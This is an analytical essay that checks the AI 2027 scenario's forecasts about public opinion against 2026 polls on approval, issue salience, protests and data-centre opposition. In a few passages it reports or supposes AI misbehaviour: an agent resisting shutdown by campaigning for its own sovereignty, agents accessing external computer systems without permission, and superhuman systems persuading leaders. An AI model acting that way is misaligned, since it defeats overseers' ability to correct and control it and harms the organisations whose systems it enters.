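Harms thinks people in 2027 will take AI less seriously than the scenario supposes. He expects plenty of hype that summer but no consensus. He thinks the best models will cost thousands of dollars a month to run at full strength, so most people will only see demonstrations. Companies can fake those, and other demonstrations will show how stupid the models still are. He predicts that most of the public will have some clever excuse for believing either that AI will never be good or that it won't change anything. He also doubts that one event can change many minds. ChatGPT's release was a big event, but he thinks most people learned from it only that AI is probably important.

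Harms therefore expects the leaked memo to have less effect. He predicts that respectable commentators will call the New York Times hyperbolic, OpenBrain's press office will offer a calmer interpretation, and whatever the President has just done will distract people. He also thinks that if 20% of Americans name AI as the most important problem, the vast majority still aren't taking it seriously. This is a harsh reading of Gallup's question, since 20% is enough to put AI at the top of the list in the slowdown ending, and someone who answers "inflation" may also be very worried about AI.

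Commenting on December 2027 in the race ending, he is "confused" that OpenBrain's approval rating is so low, because he expects AI companies and their models to be better at public relations. He expects the rating to be positive by 2028, but gives no number. By then, he predicts, systems as capable as Agent-5 will be persuading as many people as they can, especially leaders, and a large part of the population will consider AI a good friend or a romantic partner. He thinks the remaining opponents will keep quiet for fear of being ostracised, and most people will see AI as extremely important, but more as a solution than a problem.

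The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Kokotajlo and colleagues also describe the public conversation of July 2027 as confused, with sceptics still pointing out what Agent-3-mini can't do. In their race ending, public opinion starts to improve in December 2027. Both sides expect superhuman AI to win people over eventually, and they mainly disagree about the months before that, when OpenBrain's products are useful but its approval rating is still falling. Those months matter because the leaked memo causes a backlash among people who already dislike AI. If those people liked OpenBrain, the White House would have less reason to put the company under a committee.

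Harms's forecast for 2028 also relies on AI being very persuasive, which Kokotajlo and colleagues tried not to make central to AI 2027. In their post on reactions to the scenario, they describe an argument about this between podcast co-hosts Nate Silver and Maria Konnikova. Silver pointed out that good poker players can stop other players from manipulating them. Konnikova, a professional player, replied that this is easy in poker because everyone at the table is an opponent, whereas in real life people have to stay open to genuine alliances. Her argument fits Harms's forecast well, since few people are on their guard with a friend.

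### Where the −24 comes from

Kokotajlo and colleagues replied to Harms's point about approval in one sentence, writing that OpenAI's rating was "already -24" and that they expected it to get worse as people started losing jobs. They did not name the poll.

One candidate is a 2024 survey by the AI Policy Institute, in which 52% of Americans had an unfavourable opinion of OpenAI. That would produce the right number if 28% had a favourable one:

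$$28 - 52 = -24$$

The split is plausible, but matching it to this survey is a guess. If this survey is the source, the rating is from the previous year and was taken at a bad moment for OpenAI, because the survey dealt with its decision to disband its long-term safety team. In the same survey, 54% of respondents had a favourable view of Microsoft and 61% of Google, so they were not hostile to technology companies in general.

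Other pollsters found that OpenAI's net favorability was well above zero at about the time of the reply. According to YouGov's *OpenAI*, a page of running ratings, 35% of Americans liked the company in May 2025, 19% disliked it, 21% were neutral and the remaining quarter did not know it. The net rating of +16 is 40 points above the authors' figure and fairly close to the roughly +11 implied by Morning Consult's data.

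Sam Altman's own rating was much worse. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), a campaign group, put OpenAI's chief executive at −36 in June 2025, with 50% of Americans disapproving of him. Alberto's list, cited earlier, gives −16 for June 2025 and places the −36 in a later poll. Since the group's own release dates the −36 to June, the two figures are not good evidence that Altman's rating fell.

The −24 figure is therefore a weak answer to Harms, who could have replied with YouGov's +16. The prediction about jobs is a better answer, but it has hardly been tested. Few people have lost jobs to AI so far, and net trust in OpenAI has fallen by only about two points in a year.

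Early events have gone against Harms's expectation of better public relations. In April 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, was asking people to tone down their warnings about AI. "Some of the conversation out there is not necessarily responsible," he said. In May, according to Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026), students booed Gloria Caulfield, a Florida property executive, when she told them at a graduation ceremony that AI was the next Industrial Revolution. But Gemini gained trust over the same year, and Anthropic made the top 15 in a ranking of corporate reputations. An AI company can evidently become more popular while AI becomes less popular, and this might happen to OpenBrain.

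### From using AI to approving of it

The argument that the public will grow more enthusiastic about AI depends on a series of steps, each with weaker evidence than the one before. People try a product and like it. They decide that AI is good for them, then that it is good for society, and finally they stop wanting anyone to restrain AI companies.

The case for more enthusiasm is strongest for AI products. YouGov's "impression" score measures how much people like a brand. In 2026, ChatGPT scored 22.4 among Americans who had heard of it, Claude scored 15.2, and the average AI brand scored 10.4. The British experiment by Haslberger and colleagues comes closest to showing that use itself makes people view AI more positively. But its participants used AI only briefly, and the researchers didn't follow them for months to see whether the effect lasted. A better test would survey the same people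 before and after they started using AI in their own lives.

In the United States, use of AI has grown while approval has fallen. By March 2026, 51% of Americans had used AI tools to research topics they were curious about, up from April 2025, according to Quinnipiac University (2026). Over the same period, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that 32% of respondents in August 2025 expected AI's effects on society to be positive. YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026) put the figure at 26% in January 2026, a drop only slightly larger than sampling error could produce.

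This evidence shows that any positive effect of use on opinion has been too small to outweigh everything else, but it doesn't prove that use makes people dislike AI. Opinion might have fallen further without the new users, and people who never use a chatbot also read about layoffs and deepfakes. A forecaster who expects OpenBrain to become popular through its products has to explain why the positive effect would be larger in 2027.

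Heavy users of AI are somewhat more satisfied with its current regulation than non-users. In the June and July 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 29% of heavy users thought the government was regulating AI about the right amount, compared with 15% of non-users. But 63% of heavy users thought it was doing too little, as did 71% of non-users. The figures for February and March were similar, at 60% of heavy users and 67% of non-users. Non-users were also more likely than heavy users to think there was too much regulation (13% and 6%), so they don't all want the same thing from government.

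Use may not cause these differences, because people choose whether to use AI, and those who already like it are presumably more likely to use it often. Even if use explained the whole gap, a large majority would still favour more regulation after every non-user had become a heavy user.

### Good for me, bad for society

In the October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 50% of Americans said that AI was good for them personally and 49% said it was bad, according to The Pulse of NH. Only 42% called it good for society, a net score of −15, compared with +1 for its personal effects.

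This gap is real but rather small. Fifty-seven percent of adults called AI bad for society, so at least 8% consider it bad for society but not for themselves. The other 49% could all consider it bad for both. The gap between fear for the job market and fear for one's own job is much wider. If most people privately enjoyed AI and disapproved of it only in the abstract, far fewer would say it was bad for them. Five times as many called it extremely bad for them (15%) as extremely good (3%).

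Democrats and Republicans both rate AI better for themselves than for society. Among Democrats, 63% called it bad for society and 55% bad for them personally, while 51% of Republicans called it good for society and 57% good for them personally. Only about a third of people saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier, and 20% saw a big chance that it would make people more productive.

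Personal stakes seem to affect people's opinions of AI. In a Harris Poll reported by the Washington Times, 42% of Generation Z expected AI to harm their own job opportunities and wages, compared with 33% of millennials, the lowest share of any generation. In Morning Consult's data, Generation Z also has the least trust in AI brands and millennials the most. The comparison covers only four generations, but it suggests that AI would become more popular if people came to expect gains for themselves.

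Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) shows a different kind of gap. Americans trust themselves (net score +16), their family (+7) and their friends (+5) to use AI responsibly. Every other group has a negative score, including news organisations (−22) and Hollywood (−27). More experience with AI would do little to close this gap, because seeing how easily a chatbot writes a convincing letter also shows people how easily a fraudster could use it.

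Medicine is a more promising route to approval, because people can see it as benefiting everyone. Early in 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive impact on the country over the next ten years, while 42% expected a negative one. Yet 57% expected a positive impact on medical research. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 84% of AI experts and 44% of the public are positive about AI's effect on medical care. If the experts are right, a widely used new treatment could plausibly improve AI's reputation more than another year of chatbot improvements.

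### Friends and partners

In AI 2027, 10% of Americans call an AI "a close friend" in July 2027. Experts surveyed for the Stanford report forecast that 10% of American adults will use an AI companion daily by 2027, and 30% by 2040. These are not quite the same thing, since a person can use a companion app every day without considering it a friend, or feel close to an ordinary chatbot. But the scenario's figure is in line with the growth experts expect, from a level of use that Stanford HAI describes as still niche.

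Harms's "large chunk of the population" by 2028 goes well beyond the experts' forecast. Their forecast doesn't refute his, because he is imagining superhuman systems that try to be loved, and the experts probably were not. But it does suggest that companionship will be too rare in mid-2027 to raise OpenBrain's rating much. Even if all of the 10% liked the company, many more people would have to join them before the rating reached zero.

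Daily Kos' *Where do people fit into an AI future* (2025), an opinion column, cites a YouGov poll in which 88% of Americans could not imagine ever having an erotic or sexualised relationship with a chatbot. It also reports that 5% think AI will help people form meaningful relationships, while half think it will make this harder. In the Stanford report, experts and the public agree that AI will do harm in only two areas, personal relationships and elections. Poll respondents may be reluctant to admit that they could fall for a machine, and they may be wrong about themselves. Still, Harms requires a very large change in about two years.

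He also expects attachment to create a new political issue. He thinks that by September 2027 many people could believe that AIs are persons who deserve freedom and rights, partly because some people have AI partners and because the AIs claim to be persons. When YouGov asked in April 2025 whether AI systems should have legal rights or protections if they become conscious, 21% said yes and 48% said no. A fifth of the public would still be a large base for a movement if people came to believe that AIs are conscious.

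Some users appeared to show such attachment when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, at the launch of GPT-5. Users who preferred the older model's warmer manner protested online, some as if they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT again in February 2026, when, according to the company, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

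The GPT-4o protesters loved the product but were furious with its maker, so attachment to a chatbot can lower a company's approval, particularly if the company replaces its models as quickly as OpenBrain does. Harms describes a more extreme version, in which Agent-4 responds to being shut down by starting a grassroots campaign for its own sovereignty. The GPT-4o protesters were few, but they protested without an AI encouraging them.

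The same model had worried many other people. When GPT-4o came out in 2024, the AI Policy Institute showed American voters videos of OpenAI's demonstrations. Forty per cent found them more impressive than they had expected, but nearly six in ten respondents said the demonstration and release made them more worried about AI's growth, and only 24% were excited. A more capable, more human-seeming product can thus attract devoted users and make many other people uneasy, which is roughly what happens when OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini.

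In the scenario, the people who consider an AI a friend are mostly young. Many of AI's fiercest critics are young too. Only 18% of people aged 14 to 29 feel hopeful about AI, according to a Gallup survey that Axios cites. The two groups may be separate or may overlap. A pollster could find out by asking the same respondents whether they consider an AI a friend and what they think of the company that makes it.

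### Outside the United States

In several large countries, most people already hold the favourable view that Harms expects. In 2024 the polling company Ipsos asked people in 32 countries whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. In China 83% agreed, as did 80% in Indonesia and 77% in Thailand, compared with 39% in the United States and 36% in the Netherlands. Ipsos interviews people online, and its samples in countries such as China and Indonesia are more urban and better educated than the population, so the gap may be smaller than it looks, though it is unlikely to disappear.

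About 56% of Americans say they use AI tools, according to a Brookings survey cited by Fortune, so use alone can't explain why they are more suspicious of AI than people in much of Asia. The causes are at least partly specific to America. Americans may trust companies and government less, or remember what they came to dislike about social media. A forecast that treats hostility as the natural response to powerful AI could therefore be wrong about much of Asia even if it is right about America.

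AI 2027 describes what foreign governments do but includes little about what people in those countries think. After the leak, European leaders accuse the United States of creating a rogue AI and hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join in. In countries where AI is popular, voters would put little pressure on the government to make this demand, so it would have to come from fear of American power or of the AI itself. Such a government could easily drop the demand if it got access to the technology.

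Popularity abroad could also weaken an American slowdown. Harms expects that if OpenBrain shut down Agent-4, countries such as India, Russia or Saudi Arabia would be happy to host it in return for help with their economies and international standing. If the United States and China both paused, he expects enthusiasts to take their models to other countries and continue there. Governments could defend hosting Agent-4 or these enthusiasts more easily where most citizens see AI as a benefit. In China, AI's popularity would make a pause harder to defend for the country's leader, who offers large concessions for one in the race ending. He does not need to win an election, but he would be giving up something that most of his public seems to like.

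## Whether AI becomes a problem voters put first

In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), a survey of 1,012 people, 43% of likely voters thought AI would be harmful for humanity and 36% thought it would be helpful, but only 1% called it the biggest issue facing the country. The backlash in *AI 2027* requires many more people to put AI first. After the leak in that story, 20% of Americans name AI when Gallup asks about the country's most important problem.

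### Why dislike often doesn't decide a vote

Voters choose between candidates with positions on dozens of issues, so someone who ranks AI tenth will vote on it only if the first nine don't settle the choice. In the November 2026 exit poll, most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Some may have had a Republican candidate who agreed with them, but for many others the party or another issue evidently mattered more.

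Voters also tend to rank distant worries below immediate ones. Rowland (2026), in *Poll*, describes an October survey in which 2,527 registered voters picked their top three issues from a list of 21. Of these voters, 46% picked inflation and 13% picked the national debt and government spending, though the federal government ran a $2 trillion deficit that year. Karlyn Bowman, who has studied public opinion since the 1970s, told Rowland that everyone feels price rises, but debt is abstract and people don't think about it in their daily lives.

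Most people currently see AI as a long-term problem rather than one that affects their daily lives. They expect it to eliminate jobs over the next ten or twenty years, but only three in ten workers worry about their own jobs.

### Naming one problem or rating them all

Questions that ask people to rate every problem on a list give much higher numbers than Gallup's open question. The table compares Gallup's April 2026 figures with ratings from the same month in Pew Research Center's *Americans See Health Care Costs, Deficit, Inflation as Big Problems* (2026) and its *Appendix* (2026). Some of Gallup's categories are slightly broader than Pew's.

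| Problem | Call it "a very big problem" (Pew Research Center) | Name it as the most important (Gallup) |
|---|---|---|
| Affordability of health care | 73% | 3% |
| Inflation | 66% | 11% |
| Federal budget deficit | 64% | 2% |
| Drug addiction | 55% | under 0.5% |
| Gun violence | 49% | under 0.5% |
| Illegal immigration | 38% | 11% |
| Unemployment | 36% | 2% |

Problems also rank differently on the two questions. More people call gun violence a very big problem than illegal immigration, but hardly anyone names guns when Gallup asks. Immigration ranks high on the open question because a committed minority names it. In July, 24% of Republicans did, compared with 5% of Democrats. AI has no comparable group yet. Its critics are spread across both parties, so about half the country can dislike it while very few people name it as the top problem.

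Pew Research Center's list of 13 national problems doesn't include AI, and neither does the list of issues in Navigator Research's *Navigator Update Battleground Toplines* (2026), a February survey of contested districts. Anyone who worried mainly about AI had to choose something else, so neither list can measure how many people did.

However, adding AI to the list of options seems to make little difference. When Echelon Insights offered it as one of 16 issues, only 1% chose it, slightly more than Gallup's figure of under 0.5% in the same month. Allowing a second choice raised AI to 4%, level with taxes and drug abuse, while the cost of living reached 46%. The result depends most on whether people have to choose, since AI will look like a major issue if they can call everything important, but very few will pick it if they can give only one answer.

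Senior congressional staff expected AI to rank low among voters' concerns. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a spring survey, 6% of them expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues in November, compared with 93% for inflation and the cost of living.

### What the midterm polls measured

Midterm polls appear to contradict one another about AI. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent" when his firm asked what had driven people's votes (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But in an NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*).

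The exit poll let people rate as many factors as they liked. Asianet Newsable's *Voters Send Sharp Warning As Economic Anxiety Shapes Outcomes* (2026) reports that nearly nine in ten called the cost of living crucial or major. The 56% for data centres is fairly low by comparison. When voters had to pick one issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second. CBS News (2026) covers data centres and AI near the end of its results, under "emerging issues".

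CBS News also reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, but this doesn't independently confirm NBC's figure. The polling firm SSRS ran one exit poll for a group of media organisations, and *2026 United States elections* lists both networks in that group.

The exit-poll question was also about data centres, which people oppose for many reasons besides AI. In an August survey of 1,000 adults described in TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), 65% opposed building data centres in their communities. Asked why in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment and 13% expressed broad distrust of AI and its industry. Even if everyone in that 13% opposed data centres, they would be only a fifth of the opponents. Applying the same fraction to the voters who called data centres crucial gives

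$$23\% \times \frac{13}{65} \approx 5\%$$

This estimate is crude because people who feel strongly may have different reasons from the rest. But it is close to the 4% who gave AI as their first or second choice in June, and much closer to Cygnal's 1% than the headline figure is.

An issue that few people put first can still decide a close race. Each voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, so if 1% of the electorate switches from the leader to a candidate who is a point behind, that candidate ends up a point ahead. Chow (2026) concludes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centres helped shape key races. In the August survey, opponents of data centres were more likely to favour Democrats for Congress, even after the researchers allowed for partisanship, ideology and demographics. This fits Chow's conclusion but doesn't establish it, because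 many Democratic candidates campaigned against data centres and some of their supporters may have adopted the position from them.

Cygnal also asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, and respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and pharmaceutical companies. Voters may therefore welcome action against the AI industry even if AI doesn't decide their vote. A politician could regulate AI with public support or leave it alone, and would probably lose few votes either way.

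### The argument over hacking AIs

When AI 2027 came out, the presenter of the YouTube channel AI Explained thought it underestimated how unhappy people would be about AIs that can hack on their own. Kokotajlo and colleagues stood by their forecast of 4%. They argued that AI's scariest capabilities would stay secret, and that an issue's share of the answers to Gallup's question is hard to raise, with climate change at only 1%.

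This reply doesn't fully answer the criticism, because the presenter was talking about discontent and Gallup's question measures salience. The climate figures show how far the two can differ. In October 2026, still just 1% of people named climate change. That same month, 29% of registered voters told Gallup that climate change was extremely important to their vote, according to UA.News' *Gallup names top concerns of US voters ahead of elections*. That was the lowest score of the 11 issues in the survey, but it is still a large group of voters. If 4% of people named AI in 2027, many others could also be angry about it.

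Answers to Gallup's question can also change more easily than the climate example suggests. In the month after the attacks of 11 September 2001, 46% of Americans named terrorism, and 25 years later fewer than 1% did (GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans’ top concern* (2026)). A harm that affects people's own budgets can also quickly raise the share who name it. The share naming inflation rose from 1% in September 2021 to 5% in October and 7% in November (Beyer (2021), in *Gallup*).

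The war with Iran is a recent example of how much a major shock can change which problems people name. Gallup finished its February 2026 interviews before the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February, according to FOX 29's *Here's what most Americans say the country's top problem is*. By April, mentions of war in general had risen from 1% to 5%, and mentions of war in the Middle East had jumped to 8%. The combined rise is at most about 12 points, since one person can give both answers.

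By this standard, a small shock could bring AI to 4%, but 20% looks high. To reach 20%, the leaked memo would have to alarm people more than the first weeks of an American war did. However, in Kokotajlo and colleagues' story, by the time the memo leaks, AI is already doing a quarter of the remote jobs that existed in 2024, which would give many people a personal reason to care.

### Before and after the 2026 disclosures

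Between July and September 2026, AI companies and affected organisations disclosed several cases in which AI agents had accessed external computer systems without permission. These disclosures partly test the argument that secrecy keeps AI low among voters' concerns. If it does, more people should name AI as the top problem after hearing about such behaviour.

Gallup's series is the best for this purpose because its wording stayed the same. From January to July, its technology category was under 0.5% in every month except April, when it was 1%. It was then 1% in August, September and October. The July interviews ended on the 19th, before most of the disclosures.

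The change is tiny. In a poll of 1,200 people, under 0.5% means fewer than six people, and 1% can mean as few as six. One extra person could therefore have produced the entire rise between July and August. Three such readings in a row are harder to dismiss. If the year's four readings of 1% had fallen at random among the ten months, the chance that they would include all of the last three is

$$\frac{\binom{7}{1}}{\binom{10}{4}} = \frac{7}{210} \approx 3\%$$

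Salience probably rose slightly, by well under one percentage point a month, and the disclosures may not have caused the rise. Candidates were arguing about data centres in the same months, which could have led a few more people to think of technology.

Other news may have held the number down by weakening the effect of the disclosures. Petrol prices rose by 34% in the year to September, and the share of voters with inflation among their top three issues grew from 37% in March to 46% in October. The war with Iran continued, and a midterm campaign filled the news.

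It is harder to tell whether they changed opinion of AI, because pollsters mostly asked different questions before and after. In mid-September, YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others. These answers, and the widespread fear of AI hacking in the October poll by ABC News and its partners, seem like reactions to the summer's news, but neither poll includes earlier answers to the same questions.

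In Echelon Insights' June poll, 43% of respondents expected harm from AI, and in the November exit poll most voters thought that AI does more harm than good. Echelon's question was about humanity in general, and 20% of its respondents were unsure, so the difference in wording could account for the whole apparent rise.

Opinion of AI was already getting worse by March, when Quinnipiac University asked about it, so even a genuine further fall by the autumn might just have continued that trend.

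On this evidence, the disclosures hardly changed how many people put AI first, and their effect on opinion is unknown. People were worried afterwards, which suggests that the AI Explained presenter was right to expect discontent. But they didn't make AI a priority, so Kokotajlo and colleagues were right about Gallup's question, at least for 2026. Their first reason now looks weaker than their second, because the number stayed low even after some of AI's most alarming behaviour became public.

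The same result counts somewhat against the 20% in AI 2027, which relies on people reacting strongly to a disclosure. However, the leak in the story is more dramatic than anything disclosed in 2026, and it bears on people's own jobs. The 2026 incidents mainly affected organisations, so most people lost nothing from them.

Respondents to the September poll also had reasons not to demand drastic action. Most thought the United States needs AI to be competitive and must develop it faster than China, and many hoped for medical discoveries. Very few wanted to stop AI completely, though more wanted to slow it down. Voters who want to slow AI down have less reason to make it their deciding issue than those who want to stop it.

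### McGuire's forecast for 2028

In *The Coming AI Backlash*, Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, predicts that AI policy "will be the most important issue in the 2028 U.S. presidential election". He admits that this will seem absurd to most Americans, noting that AI was a "total nonfactor" in 2024 and did not appear on Gallup's latest list of important problems. AI is missing from the list partly because of how Gallup sorts the answers, but even the relevant category rarely reaches 1%.

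McGuire's argument starts from the speed of progress. He cites two studies that found AI capabilities doubling about every four months, and expects the best models to be 250 times as capable by the election. That is about eight doublings in 32 months:

$$2^{32/4} = 256$$

He then argues that the disruption will affect people personally. He expects people to lose jobs and reject economists' assurances about productivity. He also expects AI to make hacking and dangerous biology easier, and to let the government analyse commercial data on every citizen without a warrant. Since AI is already unpopular and both left and right want regulation, he thinks the current lack of federal rules cannot last.

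The weakest step is from capability to personal harm. A model that is 250 times as capable on some measure won't affect 250 times as many people, because companies take time to adopt it and may respond by hiring fewer people, which is hard to see. Disliking AI also doesn't by itself make voters treat it as a priority. AI was unpopular throughout 2026, but its score on Gallup's question barely changed.

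McGuire's forecast also requires very fast growth in salience. To go from 1% in October 2026 to 20% two years later, the share of people naming AI would have to double every

$$\frac{24}{\log_2 20} \approx 5.6 \text{ months}$$

which is not much slower than the growth he expects in AI itself. Even 20% might not be enough for first place. In July 2026, 28% of Americans named the government or poor leadership, although immigration was next among the individual problems at only 12%. The Metaculus estimate of 11.7% for January 2028 is more cautious than McGuire's forecast.

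Yet inflation's rise in 2021 shows that such growth is possible when a harm affects people's own lives, as McGuire expects AI's harms to do. AI could plausibly top the list if it causes large and visible job losses by the summer of 2028, but probably won't if it mainly slows the hiring of graduates. He may well be right that voters will care more about AI, but "the most important issue" is a much stronger claim than the evidence supports.

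AI could also help decide the election without many people naming it. According to Mills, Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, said the voters he heard felt that the world was "spinning faster and less and less in their control", and weren't angry about one specific thing AI was doing. Nazzaro and Frazin quote a campaigner who described data centres as an issue that "really defined affordability". Voters like these might tell Gallup that the biggest problem is the economy, the cost of living or the government. To test McGuire's claim fairly in 2028, pollsters would have to ask them whether AI was part of the reason.

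## Protests, opposition to data centres, and violence

*AI 2027* describes an anti-AI protest of 10,000 people in Washington in late 2026. By early December 2026, no AI protest of that size appears to have happened anywhere, and the largest reported crowds were in the hundreds. But residents opposed to data centres, the warehouses of computers that AI runs on, had already stopped or delayed dozens of construction projects. The scenario's passages on the public leave out this kind of resistance. The residents' rallies were no bigger than the anti-AI protests, but they pressured local officials who could refuse a building permit.

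### The size of AI protests

From 2023 to 2025, protests by groups such as PauseAI usually drew a few dozen people at most. Crowds grew in 2026, and London had the two largest, both covered in News' *‘Risk of human extinction’* (2026). Reports on the San Francisco protests include Torrez's *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (2026), KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026), and an AFP story that enikos.gr published as *«Stop The AI Race»*. Elbadil's *احتجاجات في نيويورك وسان فرانسيسكو تزامناً مع طرح أنثروبيك المالي الضخم* (2026) describes protests in New York and San Francisco on the day Anthropic's shares began trading.

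| Date in 2026 | Place | Crowd | Main demand | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | London, from OpenAI's office to Google's and Meta's | More than 300 | AI chief executives should publicly support a pause | A News |
| 17 September | San Francisco, outside a technology conference | About two dozen | Stop the AI race | Torrez |
| 20 October | San Francisco, outside OpenAI | About two dozen | Freeze AI until Congress and the public set rules | KQED |
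| 14 November | San Francisco, outside OpenAI | About 150 | A US–China treaty banning superintelligence | enikos.gr |
| 19 November | New York, outside the Nasdaq exchange | About 30 | Freeze AI, among other causes | Elbadil |
| 19 November | San Francisco, outside Anthropic | About 90 | A global ban on AI that improves itself | Elbadil |
| 21–22 November | London | "Hundreds" | A pause and tighter regulation | A News |

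These are round figures from news reports, and none appears to come from a systematic count, but no plausible error would explain the difference between 300 people and 10,000.

The San Francisco protest on 20 October was part of a walkout in 50 American cities and campuses, so total turnout was much larger. But the walkout would have needed an average of 200 people at each site to reach 10,000. It was organised by Irreplaceable, a nonprofit. KQED reported that climate activists, civil rights leaders and union leaders launched the group in August to "give voice to anxiety and anger about AI". Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 22 partner groups, including National Nurses United, the Women's March and the Sunrise Movement. Organisations like these can bring out far more people than a group concerned only with AI, but the walkout took place only two months after Irreplaceable's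 launch.

A broad coalition also has a broad range of grievances. In Boston, the president of the Massachusetts Teachers Association asked for "educators, not ed-tech", according to Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026). Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins* reports that the Colorado walkouts called for both a freeze on AI and a statewide moratorium on data centres. One student organiser there talked about climate change, classmates who cheat with chatbots, and programmers who struggle to find work after graduating. The protesters in AI 2027 seem mainly worried about jobs. At the London marches and the November rally in San Francisco, people talked mostly about extinction and loss of control. This may partly explain why those crowds were small, since few Americans consider AI an immediate problem and extinction is probably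 the least immediate of its dangers.

The 10,000-person protest in AI 2027 would not be large for Washington. Education International (2025), a federation of teachers' unions whose American members helped organise the "No Kings" protests against President Trump, reports that 200,000 people rallied near the Capitol in October 2025. That is the organisers' count, but even if it is several times too high, the AI 2027 crowd would be much smaller. Kokotajlo and colleagues were therefore not predicting a mass movement, but 10,000 still looks like far more people than the groups that protested in 2026 could gather.

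The forecast may be early. AI progress has been slower than in the scenario, and at this pace the capabilities the scenario places in late 2026 would arrive around the end of 2027. The absence of such a protest is therefore weak evidence against the scenario's account of how people react to AI.

### Strikes and graduation speeches

Far more people have gone on strike over AI than have marched against it. About 11,500 American film and television writers stopped work from May to September 2023, and tens of thousands of actors joined them in July. Pay was also a central issue in both strikes, so neither quite matches the anti-AI protest in the scenario. But both unions asked for limits on AI and got some. Under the writers' contract, a studio can't require a writer to use AI.

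The writers could win this because studios needed scripts, whereas a crowd outside OpenAI's office isn't withholding anything the company needs. But strikes depend on the employer still needing the strikers. In the world of AI 2027, once an AI can do the work about as well, a union that stops work may only speed up its own replacement. Unions therefore have the most power before the feared job losses, when their members are less likely to see a strike as urgent.

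The booing at American graduation ceremonies in May 2026 was much less organised. The students who booed the property executive Gloria Caulfield for praising AI needed no leaders and took hardly any risk. Their reaction fits polls in which young adults are the age group most hostile to AI. But they made no demands, so the booing can't be compared with a strike or a march as a measure of political strength.

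### How opinion of data centres changed

Gallup first asked Americans about data centres in March 2026. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, published in May, reports that 71% opposed building AI data centres in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed, while 7% were strongly in favour. In the same survey, 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant, and opposition to nuclear plants has never gone above 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001.

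Virginia has more experience of data centres than almost anywhere else, with hundreds of them outside Washington, D.C. *In this U.S. hot spot for data centers, voters have turned against*, by Halper, Clement and colleagues, describes a Washington Post and Schar School poll of 1,101 registered voters in the state. The share who would be comfortable with a new data centre in their community fell from 69% in 2023 to 35% in March 2026. Among Democrats, it fell by 44 points to 28%.

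Local benefits did not prevent opposition to data centres. Loudoun County has cut property taxes by 30% over the past decade, helped by revenue from data centres, yet 51% of voters polled there thought the buildings made their tax bills worse. The poll included only 160 interviews in Loudoun, so its margin of error there is at least ±8 points, and it can't establish that a majority held this view. It does suggest that many residents don't know about the tax cuts or credit something else for them. Rising house values may also have kept some people's bills from falling.

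Opinion in Wisconsin changed even faster. The share of voters who told Marquette Law School pollsters that the costs of large data centres outweighed the benefits rose from 55% in October 2025 to 70% in February 2026 (Marquette Today, 2026). The poll's director, Charles Franklin, called this "one of the most sudden changes in public opinion we've seen". The share reached 76% in July, but The Daily Reporter (2026) notes that Marquette had changed the wording, so the last rise may not be real.

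Three national series show the same trend. The Center Square reports Marquette's results, and Alberto lists those of Change Research, which polled 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports the third.

| Pollster and population | Answer | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Post and Schar School, Virginia voters | Comfortable with a new one in their community | 69% in 2023 | 35% in March 2026 |
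| Marquette, Wisconsin voters | Costs outweigh benefits | 55% in October 2025 | 70% in February 2026 |
| Marquette, United States | Costs outweigh benefits | 62% in January 2026 | 69% in April 2026 |
| Change Research, US voters | Oppose local construction | 26% in March 2025 | 65% in April 2026 |
| Annenberg, US adults | Oppose new ones in their area | 49% in February–March 2026 | 61% in June–July 2026 |

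Annenberg found that 61% of people opposed data centre construction, compared with 71% in Gallup's earlier survey. Annenberg's figure is probably lower because it let people answer that they neither supported nor opposed construction, and 25% did. Opposition almost certainly did not fall between the two surveys.

Majorities of both parties still oppose local data centres in the Gallup and Annenberg surveys, but in Wisconsin opinion has shifted mainly among Democrats. In the four months after October, the share of Democrats there who thought the costs were greater rose from 56% to 85%, while the share of Republicans rose only from 53% to 55%. If Democrats continue to move and Republicans don't, the issue could become partisan, which would make it easier for Republican officials to approve projects.

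Opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points between Annenberg's two surveys, but opinion of AI did not worsen. The share of people expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42% to 39%, which is within sampling error. Heavy users of AI are much less likely than people who never use it to expect a negative effect (29% compared with 54%), but almost as likely to oppose a local data centre (60% compared with 64%). More use of AI might therefore improve the reputation of a company like OpenBrain without much reducing opposition to its data centres.

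### The reasons people give

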